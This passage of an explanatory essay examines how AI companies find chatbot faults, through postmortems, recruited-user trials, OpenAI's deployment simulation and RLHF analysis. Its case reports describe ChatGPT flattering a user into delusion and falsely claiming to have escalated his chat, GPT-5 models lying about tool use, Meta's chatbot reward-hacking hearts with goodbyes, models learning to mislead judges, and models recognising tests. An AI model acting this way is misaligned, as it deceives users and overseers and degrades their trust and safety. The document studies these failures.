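| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Weeks of testing had found no loss of quality | One test in a broader set showed a 3% drop |

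The bug in the second change is good evidence for the companies' side. It appeared only after a user had left a session idle for more than an hour, and it made Claude increasingly forget why it was doing what it was doing. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, one of them by hiding it in most sessions, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later gave the faulty code, with the related code needed for context, to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, which found the bug. A code review that missed the bug in March could therefore have caught it a few weeks later by using the newer model.

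The other two changes had different causes. Anthropic knew that less reasoning would make answers slightly worse, but misjudged how much users would mind. It missed the effect of the writing instruction because its tests were not broad enough. Anthropic promised to run broader tests on every change to the system prompt and to have more staff use the exact version the public gets.

Even when users notice a fault, a company may not recognise it in their complaints. At first Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from those any popular product receives. It had had the same difficulty the year before. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an error that began sending some requests to the wrong servers in August 2025. The error affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, and 16% in the worst hour at the end of the month. Two other bugs overlapped with it, so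 users reported different symptoms and many noticed nothing. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic began deploying a fix for the routing error on 4 September, about a month after the error began, and finished doing so on its own service by 16 September.

A fix can also come too late for the next model. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's mentions of goblins rose by 175%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI removed the personality and the faulty reward in March 2026. But OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that GPT-5.5 had started training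 before the company found the cause, and staff noticed the goblins as soon as they tested it. The goblin habit did little harm, but a more dangerous one could pass from one model to the next in the same way.

### What public use leaves hidden

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, who ran a recruiting business in Ontario, asked ChatGPT to explain pi. Over about three weeks and 300 hours of private conversation, the chatbot convinced him that he had invented a revolutionary kind of mathematics, that it could break the encryption protecting the world's payments, and that he had to warn security agencies. He had no history of mental illness. He had doubts, and the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in his lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times and that ChatGPT reassured him each time. He stopped believing this after he described the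 discoveries to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were real at close to zero.

All this happened after OpenAI had withdrawn HH. By the usual measures, Brooks would have looked like a satisfied customer during this time, because he came back every day, stayed for hours and bought a subscription. Like any user who believes a false answer, he had no reason to report it.

Brooks had difficulty reporting the problem. ChatGPT told him that it had sent the conversation to OpenAI for human review, but the company confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this (*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, 2025). Brooks then wrote to the support team, describing serious psychological harm. One reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. Another gave general advice about hallucinations and suggested using the thumbs-down button. According to the complaint, a support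 agent eventually acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards".

Adler read more than a million words of the transcripts and ran part of them through classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. Futurism reports that OpenAI had developed the classifiers with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and made them public earlier that year. In one conversation, they flagged 83.2% of ChatGPT's more than 200 messages for excessive validation, 85.9% for unwavering agreement and 90.9% for telling Brooks that he was special.

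The figures come from one conversation, and Adler ran the classifiers months later. To rely on the classifiers to detect problems, OpenAI would also need to know how often they flag harmless conversations, such as one with a user who has just passed an exam. Still, a classifier that flags nine messages in ten could at least have helped the company pick out this conversation for review.

There is no good evidence that anyone at OpenAI acted on such a signal at the time. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Adler as saying that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Futurism saw no sign that the company was using the classifiers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence campaigns, but not yet for psychological distress in conversations.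 The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped any of Brooks's conversations. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress.

Brooks's case became public because he shared his transcripts with a reporter and a researcher. The New York Times also uncovered nearly 50 mental health crises that occurred during conversations with ChatGPT, and Stanford HAI's *AI's delusional spirals and what to do about them* describes a set of delusional conversations collected by Stanford researchers. A company can search more systematically because it holds all the conversations. When OpenAI analysed a statistical sample after August 2025, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. The analysis did not show whether ChatGPT had caused these signs.

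OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that the company now uses automated systems to find worrying activity and then assesses what they flag. This process still depends on someone judging each case correctly. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reported that a woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him stalk her. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions*, she alleges that OpenAI deactivated his account in August 2025 because of an automated flag, but restored it after a human review. If this is true, the reviewer misjudged a danger that the software had detected.

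Lawsuits can also make private harms public, although a complaint gives only one side. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) listed Brooks's suit in a group of coordinated cases. Tech Justice Law, which represents him, argues that the harm was a foreseeable result of releasing powerful products and "learning from what happens". In October 2026, eight state attorneys general brought their own suits against OpenAI, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

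### The failures that become famous

Well-known incidents cannot show how often testing works, because the public usually doesn't hear about faults that testers catch before release. Suppose one company's models have 1,000 serious faults and its testers catch 990, while another's have 20 and its testers catch 10. Both companies release models with 10 serious faults and may suffer 10 embarrassing incidents, although the first company's tests caught 99% of the faults and the second's caught only half.

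The sample also leaves out faults that nobody recognised after release. Famous failures tend to look strange or shocking in a screenshot. A wrong but believable answer about a tax deadline is less likely to spread, and the person who relied on it may blame someone else.

Companies could help by publishing the faults they caught in testing as well as the ones they missed, but outsiders would need to check their accounts. Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis* notes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that makes them look good. The GPT-4o updates show how little the public record can establish. OpenAI counted five updates and withdrew one, and Altman's remark suggests that at least one other was too sycophantic. Five updates are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and they are well known mainly because one of them failed.

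## Whether realistic trials can find failures before release

Researchers can run more realistic tests to see whether they find more failures before release. Two kinds have produced the most evidence. In one, recruited people use the model. In the other, researchers take real conversations with an earlier model and replay them to one that the company has not yet released.

### Ten illnesses and 1,298 people

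In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a trial to test whether chatbots help people work out what is wrong with them and where to seek care. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

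The researchers, most of them at Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3 and one used Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, most often a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group, who used their usual sources, had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care.

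Standard tests did not predict this. The researchers also gave the models 236 questions from medical licensing exams about the same conditions, and the models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%. But in several cases a model scored more than 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people who used it for that scenario succeeded.

### Where the exchange broke down

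The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of chats, depending on the model, compared with 94.9% when they had the whole scenario. People often left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

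People also lost correct suggestions between the chat and their final answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions people then listed, 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had chosen at random from the models' suggestions.

The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in that scenario were signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only one had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would have asked about that, and Bean and colleagues argue that a chatbot for patients needs to be able to ask for missing details too.

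This trial did not require a public release. The researchers reached the models through ordinary software connections and paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in all. A much smaller trial would have exposed the main problem. If 50 people had taken part and about a third had succeeded, the margin of error would have been about 13 percentage points, leaving the success rate far below 94.9%. Showing that chatbot users did worse than the control group takes more people, but not millions.

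Public use is a poor way to find this failure. GPT-4o already had a very large user base when the trial began in August 2024. But unlike the trial, real conversations do not usually show a company what illness the user has, what the user decided to do afterwards, or how they would have managed without the chatbot.

### Simulated patients

Recruiting people takes time, so developers often have a second model play the user. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their success in a scenario did not predict how often real people identified a relevant condition, and only weakly predicted how often real people chose the right level of care. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose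 the right level of care or none did.

Accuracy with simulated users was 60.7%, well below the 94.9% that the models achieved alone. A developer would have learned from the simulation that conversation lowers accuracy, but not by how much or for which illnesses. Simulated users also showed that models have trouble with requests split across several messages.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in customer service tasks when it compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. A chatbot's success rate changed by as much as nine percentage points depending on which model played the shopper. Simulation understated the chatbots' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. It was least accurate as a substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English,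 so a company relying on it could miss failures that mainly affect those customers.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 user simulators with 451 real participants and finds that more capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically. The simulators also gave uniformly more positive feedback than the real participants, which is a serious flaw when they are used for testing.

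### Newer models and real symptoms

The models in the Oxford trial were old by the time the results appeared. Bean and colleagues expected newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but could not tell whether people would do better with them. One of the researchers, a GP, wrote in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

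A larger trial in China used newer models. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial registration from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, describes 6,360 adults who used either a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models. Each person recorded a diagnosis before and after using the tool, so the researchers can measure what it added. The registration lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

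The best published evidence on newer systems comes from Google. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) recruited 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app, who gave informed consent and described their own symptoms between June 2025 and April 2026. It randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version answered health questions and left the user to decide what to mention. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these used the questions that medical students learn to ask, and two chose their own.

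The researchers checked the lists against diagnoses that participants said they had received from a health professional. The interviewing versions were on average 27.57% more accurate than the version that let the user lead. Letting the model choose its own questions worked about as well as giving it the standard ones.

Doctors also read 517 of the conversations and listed their own diagnoses. The chatbot alone listed the right diagnosis about two and a half times as often as the doctor alone did. This comparison somewhat favours the chatbot, because the doctors could not examine or question the patients.

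Google's trial therefore used volunteers to test a remedy for one of the faults found in the Oxford trial. But it measured whether the chatbot reached the right diagnosis, not whether users understood it or chose the right care. More of the loss in the Oxford trial occurred at that later stage, so users could still ignore a correct answer from a chatbot that asks better questions.

Trials like these have limits that better models will not remove. Researchers have to choose which subjects to test, such as medicine, and may miss failures in others, such as tax or friendship. People acting out an illness do not feel the fear or pain of having it. For serious dangers, Schwartz and Waters plan to give their panels harmless substitute tasks, which protects the participants but makes the test less realistic. Recruited people may also behave better than the public, as they did before Meta released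 BlenderBot 3.

### Replaying conversations to an unreleased model

A company that already has a popular chatbot can test a new model on what its users really typed. OpenAI calls its method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. The company draws a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with its current model. It removes identifying details, keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
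2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated program searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. The company adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions by which another model will recognise each kind, and counts them. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of how common it will be after release.
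5. If the company releases the model, it applies the same instructions to real conversations and compares the results with the forecast.

Suppose a user has spent ten messages planning a holiday with GPT-5.2 and then asks which museum is free on Sundays. In the simulation, GPT-5.4 reads the whole conversation and answers that question. If it claims to have looked up the opening hours when it has not, the grading model counts one case of lying about tools.

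The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These included producing sexual content, helping with violent crime, encouraging emotional dependence, and falsely claiming to have finished work.

### How good the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among the behaviours that both methods covered, there were 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the existing tests in seven (54%).

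The existing tests did slightly better than this comparison suggests. Three of their six misses concerned extremist content, where the tests had found no failures in any of the models and so predicted no change. The other three predictions were wrong. When the researchers included smaller changes, the simulation got 20 out of 27 right and the existing tests got 16.

Forecasting the actual rate is harder. The researchers measured each error as the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller, so a forecast of 10 cases is off by a factor of two whether the true number is 5 or 20. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI. Some forecasts were much worse, as these results for GPT-5.4 show:

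| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning rejects | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Realistic trials would have given OpenAI good warning that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, but no warning about emotional dependence. The forecast for calculator hacking, a form of dishonesty about web searches, was 21 times too low.

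Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was not significantly more accurate on average (p = 0.66). It was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. A company cannot know before release which behaviours belong in which group. Even when its average error is no smaller, the simulation can still be useful, because assuming no change can never reveal a new danger.

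OpenAI registered its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results, so the team could not adjust the forecasts to fit the outcome. However, only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, and they did not significantly outperform either the existing tests or the assumption of no change.

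Williams and colleagues traced the worst errors by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. The replays would have produced the same rates as the real conversations if the simulated conditions had matched the real ones. The rates often differed, so the main problem was the simulated environment rather than a change in what users asked. Without the mismatch in conditions, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since corrected what it thinks was the main cause, a difference between the software running the simulation and the software running ChatGPT.

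### Finding calculator hacking

A forecast covers behaviours that the company already tracks. Finding a behaviour that nobody has thought of is harder, and the evidence on this is a single case. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for information. OpenAI called this "calculator hacking". The user may have received the right number but a false impression of where it came from.

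The researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release using older conversations and ran their automated search on the model's replies. The search found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have known about the behaviour before the public did. A new model can show a fault that appears nowhere in the older conversations, so a company can use them to discover new faults.

This test was done in hindsight, on a fairly common fault that the team already knew about. GPT-5.4 could have provided a real test, but the researchers found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 conversations after its release, so the simulation had nothing to catch. They concluded that no new kind occurred more than about three times in 100,000 replies. That conclusion assumes that their search detects any behaviour that appears at least ten times, and one known success is not enough to establish this.

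The two calculator-hacking results also show that finding a fault is easier than measuring how often it occurs. The simulation revealed the behaviour in GPT-5.1, but its estimate of the rate in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low.

The grading model can also miss a fault. OpenAI used the same grading instructions before and after release, so a type of lie that the grading model missed under those instructions would be absent from both counts, and the forecast would look accurate. Some of the instructions also depend on the written reasoning of the model being graded, which may become less revealing.

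### Hiding the test from the model

Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for a model to recognise. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to its rate for real ones and far below its rate for conventional tests. It usually recognised conventional tests from obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

OpenAI also read the model's reasoning for signs that it was thinking about how someone would judge or supervise it. These signs appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of conventional alignment tests. The simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

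In this experiment, GPT-5.2 was replaying its own earlier conversations. A new model would instead continue conversations that a different model began, and a more capable one might detect that the earlier replies do not sound like its own.

Models that use tools are harder to test realistically. An agent working on software may take hundreds of actions, each depending on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI instead had another model simulate plausible results for each action. At first, a model asked to tell the real record from the simulated one chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the simulating model the original files, past results and read-only access to online services, this rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

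### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outsiders cannot easily check OpenAI's forecasts because only OpenAI has its users' conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Contributors got free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and explicitly agreed to let researchers publish their chats without their names.

The researchers had three newer models answer the last message in 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. In predicting which of two models would misbehave less, the method was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor would also lack access to a model's full reasoning. Removing it raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 for the behaviours that depend on it,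 though this difference could be due to chance.

These results are too rough to determine whether a model is safe to release, but they could show when a company's forecast is wrong by a factor of ten. WildChat's conversations also came from ChatGPT's models, so the method may work less well for other companies' chatbots.

### Whether simulation still depends on public release

Deployment simulation requires records from an earlier deployment. Microsoft could not have used it before launching its Bing chatbot, because records of ordinary searches contain no long conversations. The method also tests a new model only on situations that people brought to an older one. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of robustness to "any step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden additions to what a model can do. The releases they studied were small steps from one GPT-5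 model to the next.

Even for familiar uses, the researchers' sample leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI train on their data. The method is also likely to miss very rare failures. Because the new model writes only one reply, the method does not show what the user does next. It would not have found the main failure in the Oxford trial, in which people failed to act on correct suggestions, so a developer of a medical chatbot would also need to test it with recruited users.

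Supporters of iterative deployment can reasonably claim the method as a success for their policy, since OpenAI is using experience with one model to make the next one safer. But the method also weakens the case for releasing each new version to everyone to find its common faults, because a company with a large stock of conversations can find many of those faults without exposing anyone to them.

ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025 was a modest change to an existing product, and the flattery appeared in ordinary chats. Replaying a few thousand recent conversations before release would probably have produced many examples. Testers would still have had to check for flattery specifically, because general flattery is not among the 20 behaviours that OpenAI tracked in the study.

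The earlier deployment also doesn't have to be public. WildChat's contributors knew they were supplying research data, whereas ChatGPT users may never have thought about the setting that lets OpenAI use their conversations. A company with a new product could recruit 5,000 informed volunteers to hold 20 conversations each, which would match the 100,000 that Williams and colleagues took from WildChat. It could then replay those conversations to each later version until it was ready to release one. The forecasts would be least reliable for things volunteers are unlikely to do in front of researchers, such as abusing the chatbot or confiding in it for months.

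## Whether human feedback makes models more trustworthy

Human feedback is one of a company's main tools for correcting a model after a trial or simulation reveals a fault. Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect because of the mathematics of RLHF.

### How a small majority becomes a habit

The reward model gives each answer a score, r. Developers fit the scores so that the difference between two of them predicts how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

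P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a large lead for A gives a probability close to 100%. Developers then train the chatbot to maximise:

average reward − β × drift from the starting model

Drift (technically, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from where they began. The penalty β discourages the chatbot from abandoning everything it learned earlier in pursuit of a high score. For two possible answers, the best solution is:

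new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and answer A warmly agrees while answer B bluntly corrects it. If 60% of raters prefer A, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, the odds of A over B after training are e^(4.05), or about 58 to 1, so the model gives the wrong answer about 98% of the time.

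| Penalty for drift (β) | Chance of the agreeable wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

The reward model accurately reflected the raters' views, including those of the 40% who wanted the correction, but the training then almost eliminated the correction from the chatbot's answers. The same effect would benefit the public if 60% of raters preferred the correct answer, because the chatbot would then give it 98% of the time. The result also depends on the model's answers before training. If 60% of raters preferred the wrong answer, a model that initially gave it only 1% of the time would give it about 37% of the time afterwards.

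Real training is more complicated because a chatbot can give countless answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general version of the result. Under light training, a chatbot agrees with users' mistakes more often than before if answers that agree with them earn a higher average reward than answers that correct them.

That condition is stricter than it sounds, because a few strong objections can outweigh many mild preferences. For example, raters might compare ten answers that agree with a mistake against one that corrects it. They prefer each of nine agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth, which is dangerous, only 1% of the time. In log-odds, each of the nine leads the correction by 0.41, and the tenth trails it by 4.6. The average lead of the ten is slightly below zero, so light training favours the correction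 if the starting model gives the ten equally often.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour answers that agree with a user's false belief. For each question expressing such a belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and the correcting answers scored higher on the rest.

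The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept only the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and more truthful on the others. So the effect of optimising for human approval depended on what the reward model had learned from raters' preferences about that kind of question.

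### Gains and losses in the trained models

RLHF has produced some large improvements. OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by training GPT-3 on example answers and human rankings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. It invented information 21% of the time on tasks where the prompt supplied all the facts, compared with 41% for GPT-3, but it was no less biased than GPT-3.

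Two years later, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) got the opposite result on truthfulness in *More RLHF, More Trust?*. They trained four openly available models with up to 7 billion parameters, using a general set of human preferences collected by Anthropic. They tested each model before training, after it learned to imitate the preferred answers (supervised fine-tuning), and after it learned from comparisons between answers. The changes below are relative to the original models and are averaged over two methods of learning from comparisons.

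| Quality | What the test measured | Average change | Stage most responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Failure to recognise wrong actions | Fell 31% | Both contributed |
| Truthfulness | Correct choices on TruthfulQA | Fell 25% | Imitation |
| Stereotypical bias | Agreement with stereotypes | Rose 150% | Imitation |
| Privacy | Disclosure of information the user wanted kept private | Rose 12% | Comparisons |
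| Toxicity | Offensive completions | No clear change | Neither |

Much of the decline in truthfulness and increase in bias came from training the models to imitate examples, so the results are weaker evidence against learning from comparisons than the paper's title suggests. The bias test also measured whether models agreed with stereotypes. Li and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness made the models more inclined to agree with whatever a user said, which would raise the bias score even if the models had learned no new prejudice.

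These models were small and are now old. The researchers expected larger ones to show similar trends but did not test any. Later work suggests that the reward stage can add to the problem. Shapira and colleagues found that a model trained only by imitation was less sycophantic than a version that had also gone through RLHF. Neither that result nor InstructGPT's success shows what RLHF does in general, because its effect depends on which answers people preferred and how well they could judge them.

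### Wrong answers that persuade

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measures how often raters approve wrong answers that sound right. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In another, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 programming students had ten minutes to judge each program.

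After RLHF, judges approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the experiment, but the work was barely more correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24.1 points in one version of the reading task, from 41.0% to 65.1%, and by 18.3 points in programming. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the judges' simple tests.

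Chandna, Fluri and Carroll planned to build on this work but found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the software cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without any of the story. A model trained this way can learn to argue well but has no way to learn which answer is right.

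The team repeated one version of the reading experiment with a newer model, gave both that model and the reward model the full stories, and had the newer model reason before answering. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while accuracy in the original experiment had stayed at about 50%, or chance. When the team shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance.

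Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments and did not recruit human judges, so they cannot say how persuasive the corrected model's remaining errors would be. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial products trained on user feedback. But the original figures are not a good estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. The two studies suggest that feedback can teach a model to answer correctly when whoever scores its answers has the evidence needed to check them. Many chatbot users don't have that evidence when they ask about, for example, an unfamiliar law, much as the reward model was not given the story.

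### Training a chatbot to collect hearts

Companies can use feedback to detect problems or to train the next model to behave differently. Meta used the same signal for both. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can give a reply a heart, or "Love reaction", and do so for about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would receive a heart.

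Meta could use the reward model to predict, before release, whether a new version of the chatbot would receive fewer hearts from users. The researchers averaged the model's scores on 10,000 prompts for each of ten versions, none of which Meta had directly trained to win hearts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried those versions (1 would be a perfect match).

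Next, the researchers made hearts a training target, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions with different weights on hearts, each on at least a million prompts from live users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

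The 28% increase took the rate from about 1 heart per 1,000 replies to 1.28. The chatbot became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also learned to say goodbye, because people often add a heart as they leave a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The most heavily trained version began ending conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

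The reward model still correctly predicted that both versions would collect more hearts. But hearts no longer reliably indicated a pleasant conversation, because the chatbot could get them by imitating the end of one. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. The reward model also tended to give proper refusals lower scores, since people rarely send a heart after a refusal.

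Han and colleagues recommend using predicted hearts to help decide whether to release a model, but only together with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They judged the middle version a reasonable compromise. A company can adjust the weights this way only for losses it measures. Meta had separate scores for helpfulness and safety, and its staff read the conversations. For its GPT-4o update, OpenAI used users' ratings as a training target and detected the problem through users' later complaints.

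Users may also be more biased than independent raters. People sometimes prefer an answer because it matches what they already believe, and when a question contains a mistaken premise, the person who asked it is the most likely to believe that premise. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that models trained on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts become more sycophantic than models trained on ratings from independent raters.

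### Faults that users do not notice

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 24 students new to machine learning tried to repair two faulty programs, each with the help of a different chatbot. One chatbot endorsed the students' mistaken ideas, and the other corrected them. With the sycophantic chatbot, the students kept more of their misconceptions, relied more on unhelpful advice and did significantly worse. Yet 71% said they noticed no difference between the chatbots, and on average the students rated them equally helpful and reliable.

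A larger pair of studies, reported in Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), found that users may even mark down the more accurate assistant. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. The "objective" version put accuracy ahead of agreement, two versions were mildly or strongly sycophantic, and an ordinary version had no instructions about its manner. They first asked each version TruthfulQA questions and repeatedly argued for a different answer. The objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

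In the studies, 200 people discussed subjects such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions, and 198 others used one to improve emails they had written. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. They did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly differently from the ordinary one. A company choosing by these ratings would have rejected the objective version, which withstood pressure best, and would not have learned that another version nearly always gave way.

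The ratings and the accuracy scores came from different tasks, and people discussing public policy had few simple falsehoods to catch. The objective version also did not measurably improve participants' final emails. Participants may have rated it lower because of its manner rather than its accuracy.

Some users detect flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Users said they tested chatbots by asking several of them the same question, rephrasing it to see whether the answer changed, and proposing bad ideas on purpose. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a new business found that it supported even deliberately weak plans. Other people, including some dealing with trauma or isolation, wanted the affirmation and said it helped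 them. The posts cannot be used to estimate how many users notice sycophancy, because people who never noticed it had no reason to write about it.

### What flattery does to decisions

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in Science, found that people became more sure they were right after a sycophantic chatbot took their side. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people described a real conflict in their lives to either a sycophantic chatbot or one willing to disagree. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. They rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint.

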